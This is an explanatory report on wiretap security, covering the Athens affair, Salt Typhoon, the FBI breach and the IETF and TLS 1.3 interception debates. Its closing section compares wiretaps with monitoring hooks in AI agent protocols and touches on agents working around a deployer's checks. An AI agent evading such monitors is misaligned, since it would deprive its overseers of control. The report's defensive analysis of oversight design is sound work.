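Privacy advocates had opposed such laws since 2012, arguing that the government hadn't presented enough evidence of a problem or properly estimated the cost. Michael Geist, a professor who gave evidence to the committee, warned against focusing on traditional carriers, because people increasingly communicate through encrypted apps whose content the carriers can't supply. The RCMP responded by asking for a wider mandate, covering apps, satellite companies, firms that resell communications services and some makers of connected cars.

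## How have wiretap systems been abused or broken into?

In 2004, intruders in Athens took over a phone company's built-in tapping function and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Chinese state hackers later reached the systems that US carriers use for court-ordered taps, and in February 2026 the FBI detected a break-in to the network it uses to manage surveillance. These cases leave little doubt that wiretap systems attract skilled attackers, but they are weaker evidence that laws such as CALEA caused the break-ins, because ordinary security failures contributed and nobody has counted the wiretap systems that stayed secure.

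### Tapping the Greek prime minister

*The Athens Affair*, by the computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis, is the fullest technical account of the Greek case and draws on hundreds of pages of testimony to a parliamentary committee. Vodafone Greece connected its customers' calls with the AXE, a switch made by the Swedish company Ericsson. Tapping a phone on an AXE normally involves two pieces of software. One, inside the switch, copies the call and sends the copy to a police line. The other is a separate management system where phone company staff enter the details of the court order. Each keeps a list of taps, so an auditor can compare the lists and find running taps that staff never requested, which are probably illegal.

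Vodafone had only the tapping component, which came with a routine software upgrade in early 2003. Ericsson mentioned it in the accompanying letter. Vodafone hadn't bought the management system, which was an optional extra. Vodafone's switches could therefore tap calls, but its staff had no normal way to start a tap, and auditors had no list of requests to check.

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, intruders installed rogue software on three of Vodafone's exchanges. They installed it on a fourth in October but didn't use that exchange to monitor calls.

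| | Legal wiretap | Athens wiretap |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Phone company staff, using the management system | Rogue software inside the switch |
| What copies the call | The tapping component | The same tapping component |
| Where the copy goes | A police phone line | The intruders' own mobile phones, of which they had 14 |
| Where the switch stores the number | An official list | A hidden area of memory |
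| What an audit would find | A tap that matches a request | Nothing |

The intruders worked hard to stay hidden. Engineers can patch an AXE while it is running, so they don't have to cut off calls by restarting it. The intruders used this feature to alter 29 of the switch's roughly 1,760 blocks of code. The patches removed the tapping software from the list technicians would see if they checked what was running. They probably also falsified the checksums, codes used to detect altered software. The intruders could turn off the switch's transaction log, and the alarm that should have warned staff that the log was off, by typing six spaces after a harmless command.

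Their targets included the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Nobody has found any recordings, so we don't know how many of the calls the intruders listened to.

The built-in component at least saved the intruders the work of writing their own code for copying calls. They might have been able to write it, since they could rewrite the telephone switch's operating software. Vodafone encrypted calls over the air but not inside its core network, so a copy made there could be played without decryption. Encryption from one phone to the other would have protected the prime minister, but it would also have made legal taps very difficult.

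Greece's decree on interception procedures took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered the removal of the rogue software, so Greek law is not an obvious cause of the affair. Landau writes that the switch's tapping interface was designed for ETSI's CALEA-based specifications. If so, other countries' requirements had put a tapping function into a Greek network before Greece had procedures for using it. Security researcher Nicholas Weaver, quoted in Reason (2024), says that every phone switch sold in the United States has to include the capability. Manufacturers that sell the same switch elsewhere may leave it in.

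### How a text message fault exposed the Athens taps

On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software. The update interfered with text messages from another phone company, and the switch reported that they hadn't been delivered. Vodafone found this unusual but fairly harmless, and asked Ericsson to investigate.

Ericsson's engineers examined the switch's dumps, the copies it regularly makes of all its programs and data. They found the tapped numbers first and, on closer inspection, the rogue programs. By comparing older dumps, investigators could work out when the tapping had started and who had called whom. The intruders had hidden their software from anyone listing the programs running on the switch, but it was still visible in a copy of the switch's memory read on another computer.

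Ericsson warned Vodafone on 4 March, and Vodafone's technicians isolated the software three days later. Prevelakis and Spinellis think that isolating it alerted the intruders and deprived the police of a chance to locate their phones. But they also report that those phones made no calls after 4 March, so the intruders may have been alerted before the software was isolated. On 9 March Costas Tsalikidis, Vodafone's head of network planning, died in an apparent suicide. When Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in 2007, investigators had not connected his death to the tapping or identified the intruders.

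Much of the evidence that might have identified them was gone:

- The switch kept its transaction logs for only five days, because Vodafone gave priority to billing data when storage was short.
- In July 2005, during the investigation, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that staff used to reach the exchange management system. This erased the access logs, and Vodafone had kept no backups, contrary to its own policy.
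- Vodafone destroyed the exchange's visitor books once their six-month retention period had passed.

The visitor books may have been the worst loss because, according to a state report, the last person to access the exchange before the text messages failed had a visitor's badge.

In December 2006 the Greek communications privacy authority, ADAE, fined Vodafone €76 million, then about $99 million. Prevelakis and Spinellis are uneasy about such fines because they may encourage companies to hide break-ins. Vodafone had by then bought the missing management software, which Ericsson delivered in November 2005. With that software and a regular audit, Vodafone would have caught a cruder intruder who used the official list of taps, but it probably would have missed these intruders because they kept their numbers off both lists.

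### Which wiretap systems did Salt Typhoon reach?

Greig's *FBI investigating ‘suspicious activities’ on agency network following February incident* reports that the Salt Typhoon hackers breached carriers including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, and specifically targeted the systems US agencies used for wiretaps. US officials believe the hackers work for China's Ministry of State Security, which China denies. ComplexDiscovery's *FBI Classifies Suspected Chinese Breach of Wiretap Surveillance System as ‘Major Incident’* puts the total at nine or more major American carriers between 2019 and 2024, and cites an FBI official's August 2025 estimate that the group had breached at least 200 companies across 80 countries.

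In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers might have had access to wiretap systems, which its sources thought could have lasted for months or longer. The next month, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that the hackers had copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that investigators have concluded that the intercept systems were breached.

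| Claim about Salt Typhoon | How well established it is |
|---|---|
| The hackers broke into several US carriers | Officials have confirmed it |
| They reached systems that handle wiretap requests | Investigators concluded that they did |
| They copied some information covered by court orders | The FBI and CISA have confirmed it |
| They obtained a full list of US wiretap targets | Landau feared this, but officials do not appear to have confirmed it |
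| They first got in through a wiretap system | Landau raised it as a possibility, without technical evidence |

Even a partial list of wiretap orders would be valuable to China because, as Landau points out, it could show which Chinese agents the United States had discovered and which were still safe. It might reveal the same about Russian or Iranian agents.

The hackers also targeted the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 presidential campaign. Nextgov/FCW's account could mean either that they ordered taps through the carriers' intercept systems, which would make this a larger version of the Athens affair, or that they captured the calls through their wider access to the networks. The difference matters for judging CALEA, because only the first would be an abuse of the function that the law requires.

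The hackers had many ordinary weaknesses to exploit. The publicly known flaws that the FCC acknowledged in November 2025 included some in routers that carry everyday internet traffic. ComplexDiscovery reports that the hackers kept their access for three years in one network that Cisco examined. A carrier that leaves known flaws unrepaired for that long would be at risk even without a wiretap system.

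A bipartisan House of Representatives investigation suggested another factor in August 2026. According to *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026), three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and network links in the United States, which the investigation's report tied to Salt Typhoon. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that one of the carriers' networks appeared in routes to the hackers' servers. This doesn't prove that the carrier helped with the attack, but the equipment and links had nothing to do with CALEA.

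The number of countries involved doesn't show whether wiretap mandates led to the intrusions, because many of those countries have their own wiretap laws. Investigators also blamed Salt Typhoon for breaking into email used by staff on several House committees, which is a better clue because no wiretap mandate created that target. The group seems to want information about what the US government knows, and it takes this from whichever system it can reach.

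### The break-in at the FBI

On 17 February 2026, the FBI began investigating abnormal log entries on one of its systems. Associated Press' *FBI investigating 'suspicious' cyber activity on system holding sensitive surveillance information* quotes the bureau's notice to Congress, which describes the system as unclassified. The system held personal information about people under investigation and the results of pen registers and trap-and-trace orders, which record the numbers a phone calls and the numbers that call it. Greig, citing other outlets' sources, identifies the target as the Digital Collection System Network, which the FBI uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance.

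The FBI called the intruders' techniques sophisticated. The intruders got around the bureau's security controls by using the infrastructure of "a commercial Internet Service Provider vendor", which could mean either the internet provider itself or one of its suppliers. In a later statement, the FBI said only that the access came through a third party.

On 23 March, about five weeks after the discovery, senior Justice Department officials classified the breach as a "major incident". According to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), this label applies to breaches likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security or other US interests, and to those that expose a large amount of personal information. The FBI also opened a criminal investigation.

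Two people familiar with the case told Nextgov/FCW that the breach exposed the phone numbers of people the FBI was monitoring. The system did not hold the content of their calls, but John Fokker, a former Dutch police official who now works for the security company Trellix, said a foreign government could use the numbers to learn which of its contacts to drop or bring home.

Officials had not publicly named a culprit by early April. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm. ComplexDiscovery says the FBI found the techniques consistent with Salt Typhoon's. That claim deserves some caution because the Associated Press, Bloomberg and Nextgov/FCW reports on the bureau's notices do not include it.

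Later breaches have added to the confusion. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) cites sources who describe a November attack on a database of fugitives, missing people and criminal records. Hackers had also breached the FBI's jobs website in September. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December, officials connected breaches at the two agencies to China-linked hackers and an AI tool called Artex. Their account seems to concern the later attacks and doesn't identify who broke into the surveillance network in February.

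Intruders got into several FBI systems in one year, including the surveillance network and a system for job applicants. The case against wiretap systems would be stronger if only the surveillance network had been breached, but any large store of sensitive records seems to be at risk.

CALEA's security duty applies to phone companies, but once a carrier delivers the results of a tap, their safety depends on the agency that receives them. A perfectly secure phone network would not have protected the numbers in the FBI's system from the February breach. ComplexDiscovery expects defence lawyers to question evidence from the breached network, since an intruder who could read the records might have been able to change them. There is no public sign that anyone did, but prosecutors may now have to prove that the records were not changed.

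### What testers found in the equipment

People discover break-ins by accident or after long investigations, so it is also useful to test the equipment. The broadest result comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which tested phone switches that manufacturers wanted to sell to the Defense Department. Dickie George, formerly the technical director of the agency's information assurance work, told Landau in 2011 that the NSA had found security problems in every CALEA-compliant switch it tested.

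This account is worrying, but it is second-hand. George did not say how many switches the NSA tested or how serious the problems were, and Landau doesn't report whether the problems were in the tapping functions. Expert testers might find something wrong with almost any large piece of software. To measure the effect of CALEA, the NSA would have had to test similar switches without the tapping function, and there is no sign that it did.

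In 2010, Tom Cross, a researcher at IBM, reviewed Cisco's published specifications for wiretapping internet traffic, which followed the European standards. According to Landau's summary, Cross found several security problems, including one that would let unauthorised people intercept communications. This is better evidence about wiretap systems in particular, because the flaw was in the interception design, but it doesn't show that anyone used the flaw. Cross could review the design only because Cisco had published it, so the company's openness may have made it look worse than competitors that published nothing.

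A wiretap can also fail in the suspect's favour. In 2005 the computer scientist Matt Blaze and several students examined the equipment that American police used to tap landlines. Manufacturers had set slightly different tolerances for recognising dialled digits, and the researchers exploited the differences to make a pen register record the wrong number. They could also make the equipment treat a call in progress as finished. Blaze (2007) writes in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal* that some of these weaknesses survived in newer standards for compatibility with older equipment. He also observed that wiretapping interfaces seemed to get little technical scrutiny.

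That lack of scrutiny extended to the regulator, the FCC. In 2011 Landau asked FCC staff whether they used threat modelling, a standard exercise in which engineers work out who might attack a system and how. The staff took most of a confusing meeting to understand the question, then said they had never thought about it. Landau also notes that J-STD-025A, a version of the industry standard for CALEA, did not require authentication of whoever used the channels carrying call data and content, so a company could meet the standard without proving that its system could keep out unauthorised users.

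### Insiders and earlier break-ins

Security checks at the edge of a network do little to stop someone who already works inside it. In 2006, Italian police arrested Giuliano Tavaroli, a former head of security at Telecom Italia, in an investigation into secret files on thousands of people. Much of the abuse seems to have involved phone records and other personal data, although writers often describe the affair as illegal wiretapping. Telecom Italia needed many of those records to run its business, so insiders would still have been tempted to misuse them if the network had had no wiretap function.

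Investigators considered an inside job in Athens too. Few programmers knew how to write software for the AXE, but Ericsson had contracted much of this work to a Greek company, Intracom Telecom, for 15 years. One of the compromised exchanges was on Intracom's main site. Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence of an accomplice at Vodafone and thought the intruders could have worked remotely.

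CALEA requires a carrier's employee to start each tap, which is a poor defence against a dishonest employee. Landau recommends that at least two people approve access to a wiretap system and that they log in with physical security tokens. Both measures would hinder an outsider using a stolen password, and the two-person rule would also constrain an insider.

Hackers were stealing information about wiretaps before CALEA existed. In the 1980s, phone companies listed the lines they were tapping in databases kept at a few work centres in each city. Kevin Poulsen, one of the first hackers to face espionage charges in the United States, broke into the databases of PacBell, a Californian phone company. Landau argues, plausibly, that later automation made a larger number of wiretap orders easier to reach.

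Chinese hackers got similar information by breaking into Google rather than a phone switch. The Washington Post reported in 2013 that they had gained access to a database containing years of information about US surveillance targets. CALEA exempts electronic messaging, so a mandated tapping function probably did not cause the breach. Any company that answers court orders has to keep some record of them, and that record is useful to spies.

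Phone switches were also vulnerable to attacks that didn't depend on wiretapping. In 1997 a teenage hacker got into a switch in Massachusetts that didn't require authentication. The damage cut off the control tower and main radio transmitter at Worcester's airport, which closed for six hours.

### Did the mandates cause these failures?

Landau thinks that CALEA was almost certainly responsible for the carriers' loss of wiretap information to Salt Typhoon. The article making this claim appeared in November 2024, soon after the breach became public, and acknowledges that no technical details were available. It suggests several ways in which the law and its implementation may have helped:

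- Carriers may deliver taps to police over the internet, which is harder to secure than the private lines originally planned.
- Software now does much of the work that once needed a person at the phone company, and hacking a system is easier than recruiting an employee.
- Mobile carriers record whether a customer is under a wiretap order in the central database that holds each customer's services and location. An intruder who reaches that database can learn about many orders at once.
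- Several carriers may depend on the same trusted third party.

Some of these problems come from choices that Congress didn't require. For instance, CALEA doesn't require carriers to deliver taps over the internet. Supporters could therefore keep the mandate and change how carriers implement it.

When the FCC was extending CALEA to internet telephony, Landau, Blaze and the computer scientist Steven Bellovin warned that companies would have little reason to spend much on secure wiretap software. A phone company soon discovers faults in the software that connects calls, because customers complain. But it doesn't need the wiretap software for its ordinary business, and few friendly outsiders examine that software. Criminals and spies have the most interest in finding a hole in it, and they will keep quiet about what they find. A mandated feature may therefore be less secure than one the company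 wanted anyway.

Blaze told a House committee in April 2025 that "something like Salt Typhoon was inevitable", The Washington Times (2025) reported. Schneier's *Arguing Against CALEA* quotes more of the testimony, which places much of the blame on how networks have changed. CALEA's requirements have stayed about the same for three decades, while the infrastructure around them has become far easier to attack. Blaze said that breaking into a phone network was now little different from any other computer intrusion. On this view, the mandate became more dangerous because nobody revised it as the networks changed.

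The digital rights group EFF also blamed the access that companies had built for law enforcement. It wrote that hackers had "apparently" compromised this access, which companies had "likely" created to comply with laws such as CALEA.

Many officials have focused on poor security instead. The FCC's short-lived ruling of January 2025 mostly concerned basic precautions. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of senators proposed voluntary security practices for carriers and independent certification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). After the FBI breach, Representative Bennie Thompson blamed the administration's weak cybersecurity strategy and its loss of skilled staff. None of these responses depends on the idea that wiretap capabilities are inherently unsafe.

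Senator Ron Wyden asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the carriers had been negligent about security in general, not only in their wiretap systems. He also asked it to stop seeking back doors. Landau doubts that new rules would be enough and thinks the priority should be to have engineers try to break into wiretap systems before carriers switch them on, and to keep trying while they are in use.

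The FBI still argued that investigators could have access to communications without letting foreign hackers in, and called its proposal "responsibly managed encryption". Andrew Crocker of EFF called this "a circle that cannot be squared", in an Intercept report quoted by Slashdot. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told a Lawfare podcast that the CALEA breach was a vivid reminder of the worst case. He had also become less sceptical of lawful hacking, in which police break into a suspect's own device and the phone company doesn't need to provide a general access point.

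### Separating the break-in from the damage

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A wiretap system could make a break-in more likely, or it could make a break-in more damaging once it happens. Let b be the chance that intruders get into a carrier's network in a given year, and let L be the average loss when they do. The expected yearly loss is b × L. If a mandate changes these values to b′ and L′, it adds

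b′L′ − bL.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a carrier without a wiretap system has a 5% chance of a break-in and would lose $10 million if one happened. With the system, the chance rises slightly to 5.5%, but the loss rises to $30 million because the intruders also get the wiretap orders.

| Situation | Chance of a break-in | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wiretap system | 5% | $10 million | $500,000 |
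| Wiretap system | 5.5% | $30 million | $1,650,000 |
| Wiretap system that doesn't affect the chance of a break-in | 5% | $30 million | $1,500,000 |
| Wiretap system with much better network security | 1% | $30 million | $300,000 |

In this example the mandate adds $1.15 million a year, and $1 million of that would remain even if the wiretap system never helped anyone get in. So officials could be right that ordinary router flaws explain the Salt Typhoon break-ins, and Landau could also be right that CALEA made the consequences much worse. The last row shows the officials' best case, in which the mandate comes with security strong enough to cut the chance of a break-in to 1%. The carrier would then be safer than it was at the start, but it could also buy that security without the wiretap system, which would reduce its expected loss to only $100,000.

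Finding real values for b and b′ would require comparing similar carriers with and without wiretap systems. That is almost impossible in the United States because CALEA applies to all the major carriers. Salt Typhoon breached at least nine carriers with wiretap capabilities, but the major carriers it didn't breach had them too.

Known break-ins are also a poor guide to how many have happened. The Athens intruders might have continued for years if their update had worked properly. According to Landau, US intelligence agencies knew of similar intrusions by 2016, and the public has heard little about them. A carrier that keeps attackers out of its wiretap system also has nothing newsworthy to report, and might not want to draw attention to the system anyway. The published cases could be most of the serious failures or a small fraction of them.

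## What happened when internet standards bodies were asked to allow interception?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has twice declined to build interception into its standards. In 2000 it refused to consider wiretapping requirements. In 2018 one of its working groups couldn't agree on a feature that would have let banks and data centres keep reading their own encrypted traffic. Both times, other organisations designed the capability anyway.

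### Why the IETF refused in 2000

The question came up because telephone calls were moving to the internet. Telephone standards bodies were used to adding wiretapping features, and some members of an IETF group working on internet phone switches asked whether they should do the same. The IETF had never done this, so it opened a public mailing list called Raven to discuss it. Close to 500 people subscribed, and about a tenth of them posted. Twenty-nine people then spoke at a meeting in Washington. Some thought governments had no right to wiretap. Others expected wiretapping to happen somewhere and wanted the engineers who had developed the technology to handle it. In a show of hands, many opposed the features and very few supported them, but a sizeable group abstained.

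The IETF (2000) published its decision that May in *IETF Policy on Wiretapping*, which engineers usually call RFC 2804. (RFCs are the numbered series in which the IETF's standards and many other technical papers appear.) It would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards, and it gave several reasons:

- Wiretap laws vary between countries, so a body whose standards apply everywhere is the wrong place to write features for one country's law.
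- A tapping function makes a protocol more complex, and complexity tends to create security flaws even if nobody uses the tap. Somebody also has to guard access to it.
- Police could already copy unencrypted traffic with ordinary network tools, and the IETF knew of no engineering solution for traffic that users had encrypted properly.

The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping was wrong, partly because its members disagreed. But it warned that people use effective tools for purposes the designers never intended, as happened in Athens four years later.

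Its definition of wiretapping is narrower than the everyday one. A third party receives information on its way from a sender to one or more recipients, and four conditions all have to hold:

1. The sender doesn't know about the third party.
2. None of the recipients knows that the third party is getting the information.
3. The sender would normally expect only the recipients, or people who must keep it confidential, to see the information.
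4. The third party is deliberately targeting the sender or a recipient.

Suppose the shop with the refund agent records the agent's calls to the payment company. This isn't wiretapping under RFC 2804, because the shop is the sender and knows about the recording. If an intelligence agency secretly read the same calls to watch one customer, all four conditions would be met. A regulator's live feed would fall outside the definition if the shop knew about it, however much it collected. RFC 2804 is therefore a strong precedent against secret access for outsiders, but a weak one against a hook that only the deployer reads.

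### Cisco's published design

The IETF wanted companies to publish any interception designs they produced outside the IETF, so that outsiders could look for weaknesses. Cisco, which makes much of the internet's routing equipment, published its design as RFC 3924 in October 2004. The first author was Cisco's Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it adopted its wiretapping policy. In an attached note, the IETF's leadership disclaimed any knowledge of whether the design was fit for use and said the IETF had not reviewed its security.

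Baker, Foster and Sharp (2004), in *Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks*, described how a carrier could copy a suspect's internet traffic and pass it to police through a mediation device, as in a telephone tap. They assumed that the suspect might be skilled enough to trace the route of their own traffic, so they placed the tap on a router already on that route instead of diverting the traffic.

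Each tap also has a time limit, which the mediation device must keep renewing. If the device fails, the tap lapses, so a fault can't leave it running after the court order expires. A similar limit would be sensible for any monitoring hook activated by order.

Baker and colleagues called the mediation device "a prime target for attacks", but their design didn't cover how to protect the building that housed it, its operating system or its other software. Publishing the design eventually helped in the way the IETF had hoped, because it made Tom Cross's 2010 review possible.

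After the IETF refused, laws in many countries still required carriers to have interception equipment. A manufacturer therefore wrote the design, without the security review that a standard would have received.

### Mass monitoring as an attack

RFC 2804's definition of wiretapping mostly excluded indiscriminate monitoring, because it required the third party to be targeting somebody. The IETF returned to the subject in November 2013, five months after Edward Snowden began to reveal the scale of US surveillance. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014, RFC 7258) recorded its conclusion that indiscriminate, very large-scale collection of messages or metadata is an attack on privacy, and that protocol designers should make it much more expensive or impossible where they can.

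"Attack" here is a technical term for anything that defeats the intentions of the people communicating, without their agreement. The motive is irrelevant because criminals, companies and governments can all use the same techniques, so a protocol can't leave room for only one of them.

Farrell and Tschofenig accepted some monitoring, since spam filters have to read email and network managers have to examine traffic to find faults. They wrote that making networks unmanageable would be unacceptable, and they expected a balance to emerge as real cases came up. The largest such case came two years later, over TLS 1.3.

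### How forward secrecy works

TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts most web traffic. Under TLS 1.2, a company could set up its server so that one long-lived private key unlocked every connection. Many banks did this and gave copies of the key to their monitoring devices, which could then decrypt a copy of the traffic without slowing down the original. Anyone who stole the key could also decrypt all of the traffic, including traffic recorded years before.

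TLS 1.3 dropped that method. The client and server normally create new keys for each connection. The steps below follow the simplified account in *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green, Droms and colleagues, 2017), with tiny numbers added. The numbers 5 and 23 are public, and "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. The client picks a secret number, 6. It calculates 5⁶ mod 23 = 8 and sends the 8.
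2. The server picks a secret number, 15. It calculates 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19 and sends the 19.
3. The client calculates 19⁶ mod 23 = 2. The server calculates 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2. They now share a secret, 2, which neither of them sent.
4. Both sides derive their encryption keys from the 2, and they delete the 6 and the 15 when they no longer need them.

An eavesdropper sees the public numbers, 8 and 19, but needs one of the secret numbers, 6 or 15, to find the shared key, 2. With the much larger numbers used in practice, ordinary computers can't work out the secret numbers from the public ones. Once both sides have deleted their secrets, someone who later breaks into the server can't decrypt the recorded conversation, a property called forward secrecy.

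Suppose the server reuses the 15 for every connection and gives the bank's monitor a copy. The next client picks 3 and sends 5³ mod 23 = 10. The server sends 19 again. The monitor takes the 10 from the network and calculates the new shared secret, 10¹⁵ mod 23 = 5. It can do the same for every other client, and so can anyone who steals the 15. The client's software needs no change and each connection looks normal, although a client that connected twice could notice that the server sent 19 both times.

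For a server that handles a million connections a day, one stolen key exposes up to one million recorded connections if the key changes daily and up to 365 million if it changes yearly. Changing keys limits the exposure only if the company also deletes every copy of the old ones. But Green and colleagues listed keeping old keys for later analysis among businesses' requirements, and doing so leaves past connections exposed for longer.

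### The banks' request

In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, a policy group representing about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies, asked the TLS working group to delay the new version. Banks decrypted their internal traffic to detect intruders, catch fraud and trace faults. The law also required them to keep readable records of what some employees, such as brokers, wrote.

Kennedy objected to the alternatives. Decrypting and re-encrypting traffic at each monitoring point would add delay and more things that could break. Exporting a separate key for each connection would strain busy servers. Monitoring on employees' own computers would be a poor check on brokers, because they control those computers.

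The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016) replied "no", because the group was trying to build a more secure internet. Paterson also complained that the banks were late, since the group had removed the old method about a dozen drafts earlier.

Green and colleagues proposed the reused key the following July. It would be used only inside a company's network, and connections over the public internet would keep forward secrecy. They acknowledged that this was "a deliberate weakening of some security properties". At that month's IETF meeting, the chairs asked whether the group should work on the problem, and Russ Housley (2017), a co-author of the proposal, reported that the room was evenly split.

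Some opponents thought the banks could stay on TLS 1.2. *TLS 1.3 Wiretapping (2017)*, a post on the software developer Tim Bray's website, endorsed this argument because the banks were asking to give up one of the new version's main benefits anyway. Kennedy had already replied that security flaws, browser makers or regulators would eventually force banks to upgrade. That point has since become stronger, because the new encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers come with TLS 1.3.

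### Why the working group didn't adopt it

Critics disliked the fact that a server could share its key without the client knowing. In October 2017 Housley and Droms (2017), in *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter*, offered a version in which both sides had to opt in. The working group debated it in March 2018, and the minutes published by the IETF (2018) record several objections:

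- A client could agree to share its traffic without knowing who would receive the keys, and there might be many recipients.
- Governments might order companies to hand over the keys for traffic within their territory.
- An intruder who reached the monitoring system could copy all the decrypted traffic passing through it.
- TLS 1.3 had gone through formal security analysis, and this extension had not.

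Supporters described uses that don't sound much like surveillance, such as measuring an application's performance or following a failed transaction through many machines. Kathleen Moriarty, one of the IETF's security directors, asked whether they could limit the feature to connections between servers inside a data centre. The proposers refused because some of the clients they had in mind, such as payment terminals in shops, were outside the data centre.

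That refusal probably hurt their case. The idea had started with companies inspecting traffic between their own machines, but it was now hard to say where a company's own systems ended. The chairs asked people to hum for or against adopting the extension, which is how IETF groups gauge opinion, and found no consensus to adopt it. The proposers could still take it to the IETF's area directors, so it had not been formally rejected.

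### ETSI's enterprise variant

ETSI, the European body that also writes standards for telephone wiretaps, published its own version in October 2018 under the name eTLS, for "enterprise TLS". ETSI (2018) argued that industry needed it for compliance, troubleshooting and detecting attacks. According to the text quoted in *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management* (Belyavsky, 2018), eTLS used the same key exchange as TLS 1.3, except that the server reused its key and its certificate (the file that proves its identity) had to carry a notice that eTLS was in use.

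That December the IETF (2018) objected through its security directors, Benjamin Kaduk and Eric Rescorla. They were most concerned that the name might lead people to expect the security of real TLS. They also argued that the reused key broke the assumptions behind TLS 1.3 and made ETSI's version a different protocol. ETSI (2019) agreed to rename it Enterprise Transport Security (ETS) but defended the work, arguing that businesses with audit duties had different needs from users of the open internet.

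EFF worried that public websites might adopt the variant, deliberately or by accident, and expose far more people than the banks' own staff and customers. It also thought banks would do better to record what they needed on their own servers, where they could leave out passwords.

Tony Arcieri raised a different problem in a message that Williams (2018) quoted in a reply on *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*. If the bank's monitor held the reused key, it could resume a client's session and impersonate that client, even though the bank had installed it only to read traffic.

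The notice in the certificate was the variant's main protection for clients, but ETSI weakened it in a later version by making the notice optional if the client's operator had learned about the inspection some other way.

### Did companies adopt the variant?

It is unclear how many companies use ETS, because it was meant largely for data centres, where outsiders can't count the connections. NIST (2021) posted slides from August 2020 that recommended ETS as the solution for large businesses. Steven Fenter of US Bank, a co-author of the 2017 proposal, seems to have written the slides.

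NIST instead looked for methods that needed neither a change to TLS 1.3 nor a separate standard. In *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2024), it demonstrated three, which the table compares with EFF's suggestion.

| Method | What the company shares or stores | What a thief could read | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused server key | The server's private key | Every recorded connection that used the key | No forward secrecy until the company deletes all copies |
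| Exported session keys | A separate key for each connection | Recorded connections whose keys were stolen | A large company may have billions of keys to manage |
| Decrypting on the path | Readable traffic, as it passes | Traffic that passes while the thief controls the device | Extra cost and delay, and another point of failure |
| Server logs (EFF) | Whatever the server's developers chose to record | The stored logs | Developers can't predict every problem |

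NIST used the same basic mechanism as ETSI, a reused key, but put more emphasis on limiting how long the key is used. This didn't require changing TLS 1.3 because the server picks its own secret number, and the message format allows it to reuse that number.

Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) published the final guide in September. Their co-authors included Housley, Fenter and JPMorgan Chase staff. NIST's *Now Available* announced that companies could get the visibility they needed while using TLS 1.3. Nine years after their request, the banks had official guidance for much of what they wanted, and the IETF hadn't changed its standard.

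This outcome supports the opponents' view that the protocol didn't need an inspection feature. It is less reassuring for people on the other end of the connection, because leaving the feature out of the standard also left them without a standard way to learn about inspection. NIST's methods rely on the company to tell users separately, whereas ETSI's original variant put a notice in every server's certificate.

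### Where agent monitoring stands at the IETF

The IETF is now receiving proposals about agents. One of them, Gaikwad's draft on gateways, is still an individual draft, which anyone can submit and which expires after six months unless the author renews it. The banks' 2017 proposal was also an individual draft, and it got as far as a meeting where participants were divided over it.

The wiretapping policy would probably not rule out a standard for logging agents' actions if deployers kept the logs of their own agents. It would probably not rule out the MCP interceptor draft either, because whoever runs the client chooses the checks. Under RFC 7258, the designers would still have to explain how they dealt with the risk of mass monitoring. A proposal to give police secret access to other companies' agents would be refused, as the telephone engineers' request was in 2000.

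## Would hooks in agent protocols create the same weakness?

A hook that only the deployer reads would give an intruder less than a telephone wiretap system does, because the deployer already holds most of the same information. Hooks still carry risks, because agents' messages can contain passwords, some hooks can change what an agent does, and many products might rely on the same hook software. Attackers tampered with releases of one popular AI gateway twice in 2026, which suggests that shared monitoring software is a bigger danger than the protocol.

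### Hooks and wiretaps compared

| Point of comparison | Telephone wiretap | Hook in an agent protocol | Risk compared with a wiretap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the traffic | The state | The deployer, unless a law adds others | Lower |
| Secrecy | The target must not know | Staff and customers can know | Lower |
| What it watches | People talking | Software, often handling people's data | Somewhat lower |
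| What passes through it | Calls, texts and numbers | Passwords, business records and payments | Higher |
| What it can do | Copy | Copy, block or rewrite | Higher |
| Where the code runs | In carriers' networks | In any product built with the same kit | Higher |

The biggest difference from phone tapping is whose conversations are monitored. The shop's own software already holds the whole conversation about the cracked kettle, so an intruder who gets into it can read the conversation with or without a hook. The hook adds to the danger mainly if it keeps copies for longer or sends them somewhere less secure. A phone company doesn't normally record its customers' calls, so a tapping function lets an intruder capture calls that would otherwise go unrecorded. Still, the shop's conversation includes the customer's address and complaint, and some of the harm from a leak would fall on the customer.

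A hook also needs much less secrecy. The shop can show all its staff which interceptors it uses, so an unfamiliar one should stand out. It can also invite outsiders to test the code. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) argued in *Keys under doormats* against requiring government access to private data, partly because keeping the use of that access secret makes security testing harder and less effective. A shop might hide the details of a check from its agent so that the agent can't work around it, but this is a much smaller secret.

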